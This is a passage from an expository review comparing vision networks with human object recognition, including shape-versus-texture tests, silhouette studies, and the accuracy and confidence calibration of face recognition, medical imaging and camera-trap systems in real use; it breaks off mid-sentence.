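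Experimenters often show people each picture for 200 milliseconds and then cover it with visual noise for another 200. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) follows this procedure, which Geirhos and colleagues had used earlier. The noise limits how much the brain can reprocess the picture, which an ordinary image classifier can't do either, since it passes each image through its layers once. This makes sense in a study of how vision works, but it understates how well people recognise things when they have longer to look. Tyler Bonnen and colleagues found that people judging three-dimensional shape did about as well as vision models when they saw the images very briefly, and did better than the models only when they had more time.

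People can still outperform networks when they see an image only briefly. Temple University (2025) describes an experiment in which children aged three to five saw pictures for 100 milliseconds, along with distractions such as noise. They identified the objects more accurately than the best vision models, except for models with more visual experience than a person could ever have. The comparison therefore also depends on how the models were trained.

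Giving people and networks the same answer options is difficult. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, showed 50 people and 1,038 networks fragmented pictures of objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. The people chose from 12 names, but many of the networks had outputs for ImageNet's thousand classes. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), describes two ways to deal with this. One groups the thousand classes under the 12 names, which works only for networks that have those classes. The other fits a small decoder to the network's internal numbers, using fragmented versions of ten ImageNet pictures per category. The decoder makes more networks comparable, but it also gives them training on fragmented pictures. Most of the networks still did barely better than guessing,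 while people recognised objects from only a few fragments.

### Texture and shape

Experiments in 2018 and 2019 suggested that networks recognise objects mainly by their surfaces. In 2018, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reported a test of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, on 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object. The network's top choice matched the shape for only 5 of the 40, and the correct shape ranked 209th on average among its classes. The network relied on shape more for rigid, manufactured objects than for animals.

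Geirhos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion while investigating why noise harms networks so much. As Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) recounts, they reasoned that a little noise leaves an object's outline almost intact but quickly spoils its fine surface pattern. They then made pictures in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The shape-bias score counts how often an observer chooses each cue:

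shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of about 96 percent, compared with about 22 percent for ResNet-50. The researchers then trained ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in randomly chosen artistic styles, which made texture a useless cue. Its shape bias rose to about 81 percent, so the preference for texture came at least partly from the training images.

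The shape-bias score leaves out answers that match neither cue, which can make a network look better at using shape than it is. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in 2026, tested five strong networks on pictures with conflicting cues. When only the outline indicated the shape, the networks named the shape in 35 percent of trials and the texture in 27 percent. Leaving out their other answers gives a shape bias of 56 percent. People named the shape in 87 percent of trials. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers told people which cue to name and gave the networks no such instruction. But the instruction can't explain the whole gap, because the networks named either the shape or the texture in only about 61 percent of trials.

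Some researchers doubt that networks favour texture over shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* describes experiments that weaken one cue at a time instead of setting the two against each other. ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its original performance after a filter smoothed away the texture, and 83 percent after the researchers disrupted the shape by cutting the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces. It therefore depended about equally on texture and shape.

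Shuffling the pieces destroys the overall shape but leaves many local outlines intact, such as an ear or the curve of a wheel. A network that recognises these parts but not their arrangement would do well on the shuffled pictures and badly on the silhouettes with conflicting textures. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) report an experiment that fits this explanation. They rearranged animal silhouettes so that the local features survived but the whole no longer had the form of the animal. People became less accurate, but the networks did not. The evidence that networks are weak at recognising overall shape is therefore better than the evidence that they generally rely more on texture than on shape.

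Newer models vary a great deal in how much they use overall shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measures this with pairs of pictures built from the same pieces, which form one object in the first picture and a different object in the second. A model gets credit only if it recognises both, which it can't do from the pieces alone. DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP were among the best. All three are vision transformers, and none learned mainly from class labels.

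Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, the older design that slides small filters over the image, have a texture bias because of their design, and that more data will not remove it. ResNet-50's shape bias rose after training on repainted pictures, which counts against the strongest version of this view unless the network had only become better at using local outlines.

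Multimodal language models had similar difficulties in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). They had to find a matching flat shape after both its texture and orientation had changed. Every model was right less than 80 percent of the time, while people were right almost every time.

### Two silhouette tests with opposite results

Two studies from the summer and autumn of 2026 disagree about whether networks have caught up with people at recognising objects by shape. In September, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a study in the journal iScience comparing people with more than 200 networks. According to the Swiss news site cash.ch, they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, some became patches of texture without an outline, and some were filled with many small copies of objects, which kept the inner details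 but destroyed the usual outline.

People did better than the networks whenever only the overall shape was available. No network fully matched the human pattern of recognition across the different kinds of image, as He told ABC Color in *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* (2026). Models trained on images together with text came closer to people overall, but lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue. When the researchers filled silhouettes with small crosses in a follow-up experiment, people still named the objects easily, but most models gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" and "chain mail" for cats and butterflies.

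Athreya and Malladi had reported nearly the opposite a month earlier. They tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes from 16 classes and compared them with ten people from the 2019 study by Geirhos and colleagues. The people averaged 71.9 percent, and 34 of the models scored higher. Only four, all multimodal language models, matched the error consistency of the average pair of people.

| Observer | Accuracy on silhouettes (%) | Error consistency with people |
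|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9 | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0 | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8 | 0.365 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8 | 0.315 |
| ViT-B/16, a supervised transformer | 76.2 | 0.218 |

GPT-5.5 and ViT-B/16 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5.5's errors were much more like people's. GPT-5.5 gave the most common human answer 80.0 percent of the time, more often than it gave the right one, so it shared some of people's typical mistakes. SigLIP gave the right answer more often than the most common human one, partly because it recognised silhouettes that most people misread.

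Of the 34 models that scored above the human average, at least 20 have a 95 percent range that includes that average, so their lead may be due to chance. The ranges are wide because the test used only 80 images. The ten people's scores also varied widely, from 59 to 84 percent. Only GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher than the best person, and its score leaves out six silhouettes for which it gave no usable answer.

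Viewing time probably explains part of the disagreement with Kato and colleagues. The ten people saw each silhouette for a fifth of a second, while the models had no comparable limit. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, students with unlimited viewing time identified 97 percent of the silhouettes. Those were different silhouettes, but a similar score on Athreya and Malladi's images would put people ahead of all 45 models.

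The answer options and the readout also helped Athreya and Malladi's models. Their prompt for language models lists 16 names, such as "bear", "bottle" and "truck", so a model that would otherwise answer "chain mail" has to pick a name from the list, and a vague impression of the outline may be enough to pick the right one. For the 15 models that don't produce text, the researchers fitted the readout on 80 other silhouettes from the same collection, so it was trained on black shapes from each class. The wrong answers that cash.ch lists for Kato and colleagues' networks are all names of ImageNet classes, so those networks were probably choosing among a thousand classes, which makes the task harder and allows answers based on texture.

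The images may also have favoured the models. Geirhos and colleagues made the silhouettes from photographs that four networks had classified correctly, so the collection leaves out objects that those networks misclassified even in full colour. Kato and colleagues' images cover 48 categories instead of 16, so they probably also include more objects with similar outlines.

The choice of models can't be the main explanation, because ResNet-50, which dates from 2015, did slightly better than the average person in Athreya and Malladi's test. Their result is good evidence that many models can use an outline to choose among 16 familiar things, but weak evidence that models recognise shapes better than people do, because the time limit, the options and the readout all favoured the models. A direct test would give both groups of models and a new group of people the same silhouettes, with the same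 list of names and both short and unlimited viewing times.

### Distortions graded by human difficulty

Silhouettes are one kind of difficult image, and comparing different kinds requires a common scale. ImageNet-C uses AlexNet's errors as that scale, while Xu and colleagues use people's errors. They reanalysed a public collection of human answers to images with 65 combinations of distortion type and strength. Four people responded to each combination, choosing from 16 possible answers.

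They first convert each accuracy p into its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. The difficulty of a distortion is then

Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on clear images) / standard deviation on clear images

For example, suppose people average 95 percent on clear images and 75 percent on blurred ones. The logits of these averages are about 2.94 and 1.10. If the standard deviation on clear images is 0.5, Δ is about −3.7. If blur and low contrast have the same Δ, they are equally hard for people.

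Xu and colleagues sorted the conditions into four groups by difficulty. In the easiest group, which includes clear images, models were usually more accurate than people. But people were often more accurate under strong low-pass filtering, a form of blur that removes fine detail and leaves only broad patches of light and dark. This is what one would expect if people make more use of overall shape. The accuracy ranking of people and models changed little as the images got harder under high-pass filtering, which keeps edges and removes the broad patches, and under reduced contrast.

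People did no better than chance on the hardest group of images, and their errors had little in common. These images can't be used to test whether a model sees as people do, because there is hardly any shared human pattern to match. Averaging over all strengths of a distortion mixes these images with useful ones.

At moderate difficulty, people's errors matched each other's more closely than any group of models' errors matched people's. Models trained on both images and text resembled people most consistently, but none came near the level of agreement between people. Four language models did reach that level on silhouettes. Both results may be right, since the models and images were different. Xu and colleagues also compare convolutional networks with vision transformers, but their abstract and introduction contradict each other on which is more human-like on moderately hard images.

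### Rising accuracy and stalled likeness

Networks that recognised objects more accurately used to resemble primate brains more closely. Soon after the 2012 ImageNet result, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images similarly to neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region of the primate brain involved in the same task. This raised the hope that better engineering would automatically produce better models of vision.

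Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks' likeness to primates had stopped rising with accuracy. On three benchmarks of likeness to primate perception and brain activity, scores levelled off and in some cases fell as accuracy approached or passed the human level. They suggest that the most accurate networks use visual strategies that primates don't, and argue that vision science should develop its own training methods. Athreya and Malladi's figures loosely fit this, since accuracy and error consistency had a rank correlation of only 0.38 across their 45 models. But their four most human-like models were recent, so likeness can still improve in some respects.

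Training can also aim at likeness directly. In a paper in *Nature* in 2025, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and pick the one that fits least well with the other two. A network can do the same task by comparing its internal representations. If s_ab is the similarity between its representations of pictures a and b, a common rule for the probability that it picks c is

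P(c is the odd one out) = exp(s_ab) / (exp(s_ab) + exp(s_ac) + exp(s_bc))

The researchers first trained a teacher network to imitate people's choices. They then used the teacher to adjust the representations of other networks, so they didn't have to collect human judgements for every picture. One aim was to capture broad distinctions, such as that between animals and tools, as well as fine ones. The adjusted networks agreed better with people on a range of similarity tasks. They also learned new classes better from few examples and lost less accuracy under distribution shift.

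This is the best evidence so far that making a network more human-like can make it more reliable, but the extra information about categories may have helped for reasons mostly unrelated to human-likeness. A network that agrees with people about which images are similar may also still make different mistakes from them. Athreya and Malladi ranked models by how human-like they were on four tasks, including silhouettes and an odd-one-out test. The rankings agreed only weakly across tasks, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.62.

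### What likeness to people is worth

A network that recognises things as people do should cope better when fine detail disappears. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026), people fall back on a rough outline in conditions such as fog or dusk, or when an object is partly hidden. Human-like errors are also easier to anticipate. If a network fails mainly on pictures that people find hard, rather than on sharp, ordinary ones, users can tell which pictures need a second check.

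Human-like cues and reliability do not necessarily go together. Training on repainted pictures made networks both more robust and more reliant on shape, and Geirhos and colleagues saw the two improvements as connected. Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the variety of styles in the training pictures caused the gain in robustness to damaged images, and that the stronger shape bias was only a by-product. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, even networks that resist deliberate attacks disagreed with people about many contentious images.

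Making similar errors can even be a disadvantage when a person and a network check each other's work. Suppose each is right on 900 of 1,000 images. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about 10 images, and comparing their answers exposes most of the other mistakes. If their error consistency is 0.5, both are wrong on 55 images, and on those neither is likely to correct the other. A radiologist who wants a second opinion would therefore be better served by a network that makes equally few errors but on different images.

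## Recognition systems in use and their confidence scores

Hospitals, police forces and wildlife researchers run recognition networks on images that are not in any benchmark, and usually nobody checks the answers. Where researchers have checked, the loss of accuracy has ranged from almost nothing to more than half.

### Face recognition

A face recognition system turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two such lists are, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, the system reports that the photographs show the same person. A false match occurs when the system links photographs of two different people, and a miss occurs when it fails to link two photographs of the same person.

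The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs of people whose identities it knows. In one-to-one comparison, as at a passport gate, the leading algorithms of 2020 failed to match 0.25 to 0.35 percent of pairs showing the same person in visa photographs and mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. Their thresholds allowed one false match per million comparisons for visa photographs and one per 100,000 for mugshots. Low error rates are now common. In March 2026, an algorithm that missed 1.08 percent of true matches on border photographs, at one false match per million comparisons, ranked only 112th of more than 350 (Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with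 updated algorithm*).

One-to-many search looks for a face in a gallery, a stored collection of photographs. NIST measures misses by searching for people who are in the gallery and counting the searches in which the right person does not score at or above the threshold. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that in 2023 an algorithm from the company Idemia matched 99.88 percent of faces correctly in a mugshot test with 12 million people. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15 percent for NEC, another leading developer. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that its errors on visa and border photographs, which are less uniform than mugshots, fell by more than 40 percent between its 2025 and 2026 entries.

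These are among the best results for any recognition task, but most of the photographs are good. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) tested one-to-many search mainly on a collection of 26.6 million reasonably well controlled portraits. Accuracy can be much lower on pictures of people who are not posing. William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2020 that one leading algorithm's error rate in NIST's tests rose from 0.1 percent on mugshots to 9.3 percent on pictures taken "in the wild".

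Some apparent misses come from the test data, as they do on ImageNet. NIST's mugshot collection included side views, tattoos and faces printed on T-shirts. The measured miss rate fell for every algorithm when NIST changed how it treated such images (NIST, *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, 2021).

### Thresholds, large galleries and false matches

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. The right setting depends on the size of the gallery, because every search compares the new face with every stored one. At one false match per million comparisons, and if comparisons were independent, a search of 1,000 faces would produce a false match about once in 1,000 searches. A search of 12 million faces would produce 12 false matches on average. Reducing that to one per 1,000 searches would require a false match rate of about one in 12 billion comparisons.

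Real comparisons are not independent, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes that larger galleries contain more people who look alike. This makes the low miss rates on 12 million mugshots impressive, but they mean little without the false-positive setting at which NIST measured them.

Police often search without a threshold, so the system returns the most similar faces for an investigator to examine. Such a search produces candidates even when the person in the picture is not in the gallery, and the better the algorithm, the more the wrong candidates will resemble that person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to misidentification, as of March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, spent 11 hours in detention for a carjacking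 while eight months pregnant. Her case also involved an obvious human failure to check the match, since surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Nobody knows how many searches the police ran or how many wrongful arrests went undocumented, so these cases cannot give an error rate.

NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences found that false match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Suppose a shop compares every customer with a list of 1,000 suspected thieves, and its threshold gives one false match per million comparisons for one group and 100 per million for another. An innocent customer in the first group then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match, while one in the second has almost a 1 in 10 chance.

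The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and false matches led its staff to confront or search customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists notes that false positives were more frequent in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. Because few customers are on a shop's watchlist, most alarms can be false even when the system is accurate.

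Verihubs, an identity-verification company, cites a later NIST finding that miss rates vary more between algorithms than between demographic groups. A buyer can therefore reduce misses for everyone by choosing a better algorithm. But the finding does not cover false matches, which are the errors that harm innocent customers.

### Chest X-rays, eye photographs and mammograms

John Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 how a network can do well on a test by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. They trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They evaluated the networks by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing,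 and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health. Sorting the images by source alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A network could identify the source of more than 99.9 percent of the images.

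Zech and colleagues then varied the shortcut directly by drawing training sets in which pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one. The tenfold difference improved results on held-out images from the same hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. It doesn't establish how much of the original drop came from that cue, because the hospitals also differed in patients and equipment. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, since only about 1 percent of the 3,807 images from there showed pneumonia.

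A network can also read images accurately but fail in the clinic because it rejects too many of them. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and had matched specialists on stored photographs. For their 2020 paper, they observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses took the photographs, often in rooms that were not dark enough. In the first six months, the network rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21 percent) because of poor quality. Clinics had to refer those patients to a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

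Beede and colleagues studied how the clinics worked and did not measure whether the diagnoses were right. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues measured this in 2022, with 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The network correctly judged whether the disease threatened sight in 94.7 percent of patients, compared with 93.5 percent for specialists who read the same photographs. Its accuracy on stored photographs had carried over to new ones, but the system still referred patients whose photographs it could not grade.

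More recent studies have measured what happens to patients. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, a network scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read each mammogram, or two if its score was among the highest. In the 2025 results, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the network's help and 5.0 with ordinary double reading, and they had 44 percent fewer readings to do with the network. In the 2026 follow-up, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the network group and 1.76 in the double-reading group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, a difference small enough to be chance. Because the trial assigned women at random, it is much better evidence of benefit than a test score. It doesn't measure the network's own accuracy, since radiologists made the decisions.

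### Wildlife cameras at new sites

Camera traps are motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the field, often for months. Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, trained a network to recognise 58 species or groups of species in 3 million pictures from 18 studies in ten US states. They trained a second network only to say whether a picture contained an animal. They then tested both on collections from elsewhere:

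| Test images | Task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the 18 studies | Name the species | 96.8 |
| Saskatchewan, Canada | Name the species | 91.3 |
| Caltech Camera Traps, USA | Name the species | 56.2 |
| ENA24, USA | Name the species | 50.7 |
| Missouri, USA | Name the species | 36.3 |
| Held-out images from the 18 studies | Animal or empty | 97.3 |
| South Africa, Tanzania and New Zealand | Animal or empty | 90.6–94.1 |

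The held-out images were a random tenth of the collection, so the network had usually seen other pictures from the same cameras. That probably explains part of the 96.8 percent accuracy. Accuracy at new sites rose as the researchers trained on more of the 18 studies. The results can't separate the effect of unfamiliar backgrounds from that of different cameras or a different mix of species, because all of these changed together.

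*Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, a Perspective article in *PLOS Biology* by O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), includes the drop from 97 to 36 percent. They argue that benchmark accuracy predicts accuracy in use only if the test images vary in the same ways as the images the model is later used on. In the field, distance, angle, background and other animals combine in too many ways for any test set to cover. They conclude that most measures of how well a model transfers are severely misleading outside highly constrained uses, and that the only true test is on images from the intended use.

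The article presents no new data, and it quotes the worst result from Tabak and colleagues' four sites without mentioning the 91 percent in Saskatchewan. Its broad conclusion also needs qualifying, because Miller and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy predicts which models will do better on many natural shifts. But a user with one model needs to know how accurate that model will be, so the article's advice to test locally is sound.

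*Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) gives broader support for the Perspective's claim by reviewing 201 camera-trap studies. Only 62 percent tested a system beyond its training data, and that share had not risen since 2020. Measured losses in performance ranged from about six to nearly 70 percentage points. In one case, a detector scored 96 percent on a test that shared material with its training set and 26 percent in the field. Alsini searched one database and was the only human reviewer, and the studies used different measures, so these figures show the range of losses but not a typical loss.

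The review attributes much of the loss to the cameras being fixed, which lets a model rely on the scenery instead of the animal. One system's accuracy rose from 57 to 95 percent when researchers isolated the animal from the background. Training on a few hundred local pictures per species usually recovers much of the lost accuracy. But the scenery at a single site also changes over time. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study*, which tested models on pictures from 546 camera traps in chronological order, warns that adapting a model carelessly can make it worse.

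### Where accuracy carried over

Networks trained for a narrow task on images with varied backgrounds can do well at new sites. AIhub's *Wildlife researchers train AI to better identify animal species* (2025) describes a network that recognised bighorn sheep with almost 90 percent accuracy after training on only 10,000 images. It was about as accurate at new sites in the same region, as long as the backgrounds in its training images were varied enough.

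In a larger study, researchers at Washington State University and Google tested whether a network could replace human reviewers completely. They ran SpeciesNet, a general wildlife model from Google, on pictures from Washington state, Glacier National Park in Montana and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala. They then fitted statistical models of where each species lives, once with the network's identifications and once with the experts'. The conclusions agreed in roughly 85 to 90 percent of cases, according to Washington State University's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (2026). Using the network also reduced the time needed from between six months and a year to days.

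This does not mean that SpeciesNet named 85 to 90 percent of animals correctly, because the statistical models use repeated observations of each site and so can tolerate misses. If a deer passes a camera ten times and the network recognises it 70 percent of the time, its chance of missing all ten visits is 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), the researchers' own summary, adds that the network's identifications recovered many of the same relationships between species and features such as elevation.

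False identifications are more dangerous because they can make an absent species seem present. If a camera takes 1,000 pictures at a site with no jaguars and the network mistakes 0.5 percent of them for jaguars, the site will seem to have five jaguar sightings. In a simulation in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, precision (the share of a network's identifications of a species that are correct) was the best predictor of whether statistical models that use the identifications were accurate. Errors were a particular risk for rare and nocturnal species. The SpeciesNet study covered only a small subset of the species that might appear, and very rare or easily confused animals remained a problem. Google's involvement is another reason for others to repeat the study.

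General-purpose models have the same weakness with rare animals. *Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 10,000 photographs of vertebrate species found in Colombia, divided equally among amphibians, birds, fishes, mammals and reptiles. Accuracy rose with the number of public photographs of a species. For species near the bottom tenth by that count, a fitted curve predicted accuracy of 41 percent for mammals and 6 to 12 percent for most other groups. The shortage of pictures may not be the only cause, because rarely photographed species may also be harder to tell apart. The prompt also required an answer for every photograph, whereas a careful user would let the model leave an answer blank.

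### Calibration and ranking

Researchers could find these errors because they had labels. A clinic or a nature reserve usually has none, because the network is meant to do the labelling. The University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think* reports a warning from one of the *PLOS Biology* article's researchers that people often notice a failure only after extensive damage. The network's confidence, usually its largest softmax probability, is often the only sign of a possible error.

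A network's confidence scores can be useful because they are calibrated, meaning they match how often the network is right, or because they rank answers well, meaning right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A network can have one quality without the other. If it is right on 80 percent of images and reports 80 percent confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from the scores which answers are wrong. If it reports 99 percent on every right answer and 98 percent on every wrong one, it is badly calibrated, but a user could find every error by setting a threshold between the two scores.

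Developers often correct calibration by temperature scaling. They divide the network's scores z by a number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Developers choose T, the number that divides the network's scores, on labelled images so that confidence matches accuracy. With two classes whose scores differ by 3, the network's confidence is 95 percent when T is 1 and 82 percent when T is 2, but its answer is the same. The correction suits the images used to choose T, and Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, point out that many calibration methods fail to keep confidence and accuracy aligned under distribution shift. Multimodal language models were also overconfident on WorldVQA's obscure objects, though that test selected difficult questions.

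### Answering only above a threshold

Users can have a network answer only when its confidence reaches a threshold and send the remaining images to a person. Coverage is the share of images that the network answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose that a network names animals in 1,000 pictures from familiar cameras and 1,000 from a new site, with these results:

| Confidence | Familiar: right | Familiar: wrong | New site: right | New site: wrong |
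|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 594 | 6 | 340 | 60 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 180 | 20 | 130 | 70 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 78 | 42 | 90 | 110 |
| Below 0.50 | 28 | 52 | 40 | 160 |

Adding up the rows above each threshold gives the coverage and the error rate:

| Threshold | Familiar: coverage (%) | Familiar: error (%) | New site: coverage (%) | New site: error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 12.0 | 100 | 40.0 |
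| 0.50 | 92 | 7.4 | 80 | 30.0 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 3.3 | 60 | 21.7 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 1.0 | 40 | 15.0 |

On familiar images, a confidence threshold of 0.95 cuts the error rate from 12 to 1 percent but leaves 400 pictures for people to label. At the new site, the same threshold also removes most errors, but 15 percent of the accepted answers are still wrong, while a user relying on the original test would expect 1 percent. The user can't see these errors without labels, but can see that coverage has fallen from 60 to 40 percent, a sign that the images have changed.

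The best confidence threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. Alsini describes an Arctic monitoring project that automatically accepts labels with confidence above 0.9, and a European classifier whose developers let users set the threshold because partners disagreed about which errors mattered most. Declining to answer also has drawbacks, as it did for the Thai patients whose eye photographs the network rejected.

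### How well confidence finds errors under shift

AUROC can also measure how well confidence ranks answers. Used this way, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example above, it falls from about 0.90 on familiar images to 0.78 at the new site, counting ties within each confidence group as half.

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (October 2026), Wonseok Shin and Songkuk Kim measured this for several networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows their results for ordinary softmax confidence.

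| Test images | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-C, noise | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Confidence scores kept most of their ability to rank right answers above wrong ones on noisy pictures and artistic renditions. A fixed confidence threshold can still let through more wrong answers on these images, because systems make more mistakes on them. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. That collection was built from pictures an earlier ResNet-50 got wrong, so the result is probably worse than it would be on an ordinary sample of difficult pictures.

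Shin and Kim tried to improve the ranking with a method they call CANARY. A classifier's last layer reduces several hundred internal numbers to a score for each class, and the confidence is a single number calculated from those scores. CANARY looks at variation in the internal numbers that this confidence largely ignores. It removes the 512 directions in which the training images vary most, and then measures how far the remainder lies from that of training images in the predicted class. If the remainder is unusual for a wolf, the answer "wolf" becomes more suspect. The method converts this distance and the ordinary confidence into percentiles, s_r and s_m, and combines them:

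S = w × ln s_m + (1 − w) × ln s_r

The weight w, chosen on ordinary validation images, was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the ImageNet networks, so the ordinary confidence always had the larger weight. On a measure that allows for differences in accuracy, CANARY matched or beat that confidence in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shifted test set. The gains were small. Average AUROC across the shifted sets rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.832 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4, whose ordinary confidence was less informative. CANARY can't detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class in every respect it measures.

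*Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that image-text models such as CLIP and SigLIP can rate an image as very similar to the name of the wrong class. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues recorded how the model represents typical training images of each class, then lowered the confidence of answers whose image was unusual for the class named. Across five image collections, this raised AUROC by 4 to 23 percent over the next best method. It worked with as few as ten images per class, but those have to be labelled and reasonably similar to the images the model is used on.

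### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, state the guarantee as

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is a new image, Y is its label, C(X) is the set of answers and α is the accepted rate of failure.

Suppose a user wants the set of labels for each image to contain the correct one 90 percent of the time, and has 999 labelled images that the network did not train on. For each of these images, the user calculates a score that is higher when the network does worse, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The user takes the 900th smallest score as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every class to which the network gives a probability of at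 least 0.15. For a picture of a desk, the set might contain "computer mouse" at 0.50 and "computer keyboard" at 0.30 but leave out "printer" at 0.05.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. In 900 of those places, the score is no higher than the cutoff, so the set includes the correct label. This holds however good the network is, though a poor network produces larger sets.

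The step about equally likely places requires exchangeability, which means that the new image and the labelled ones could swap positions without changing the probabilities. Distribution shift breaks this requirement. If the network does worse on pictures from a new forest, their scores tend to be higher, and the set may contain the correct label only 60 or 70 percent of the time rather than the intended 90. Even without a shift, the guarantee is only an average over all pictures. If one picture in ten shows a rare animal, the sets could contain the correct label for 94 percent of pictures of common animals and 54 percent of pictures of rare ones and still reach 90 percent overall.

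Correia and Louizos reduce the damage from a shift in the images by giving some labelled images more weight than others. The user doesn't know the correct label of a new image but can calculate the score for each possible label, and the true score must lie between the smallest and largest of these. This range limits how far the actual success rate can fall below the target rate, and they choose the weights that make the limit as tight as possible. They tested the method on ImageNet-C and on camera-trap pictures. It reduces the shortfall but can't guarantee the target rate under every possible shift.

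### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods use a network's confidence on a whole batch of unlabelled images to estimate its accuracy there. Deng and colleagues compare twelve measures of this kind. One, called difference of confidence, starts from the accuracy on familiar labelled images and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

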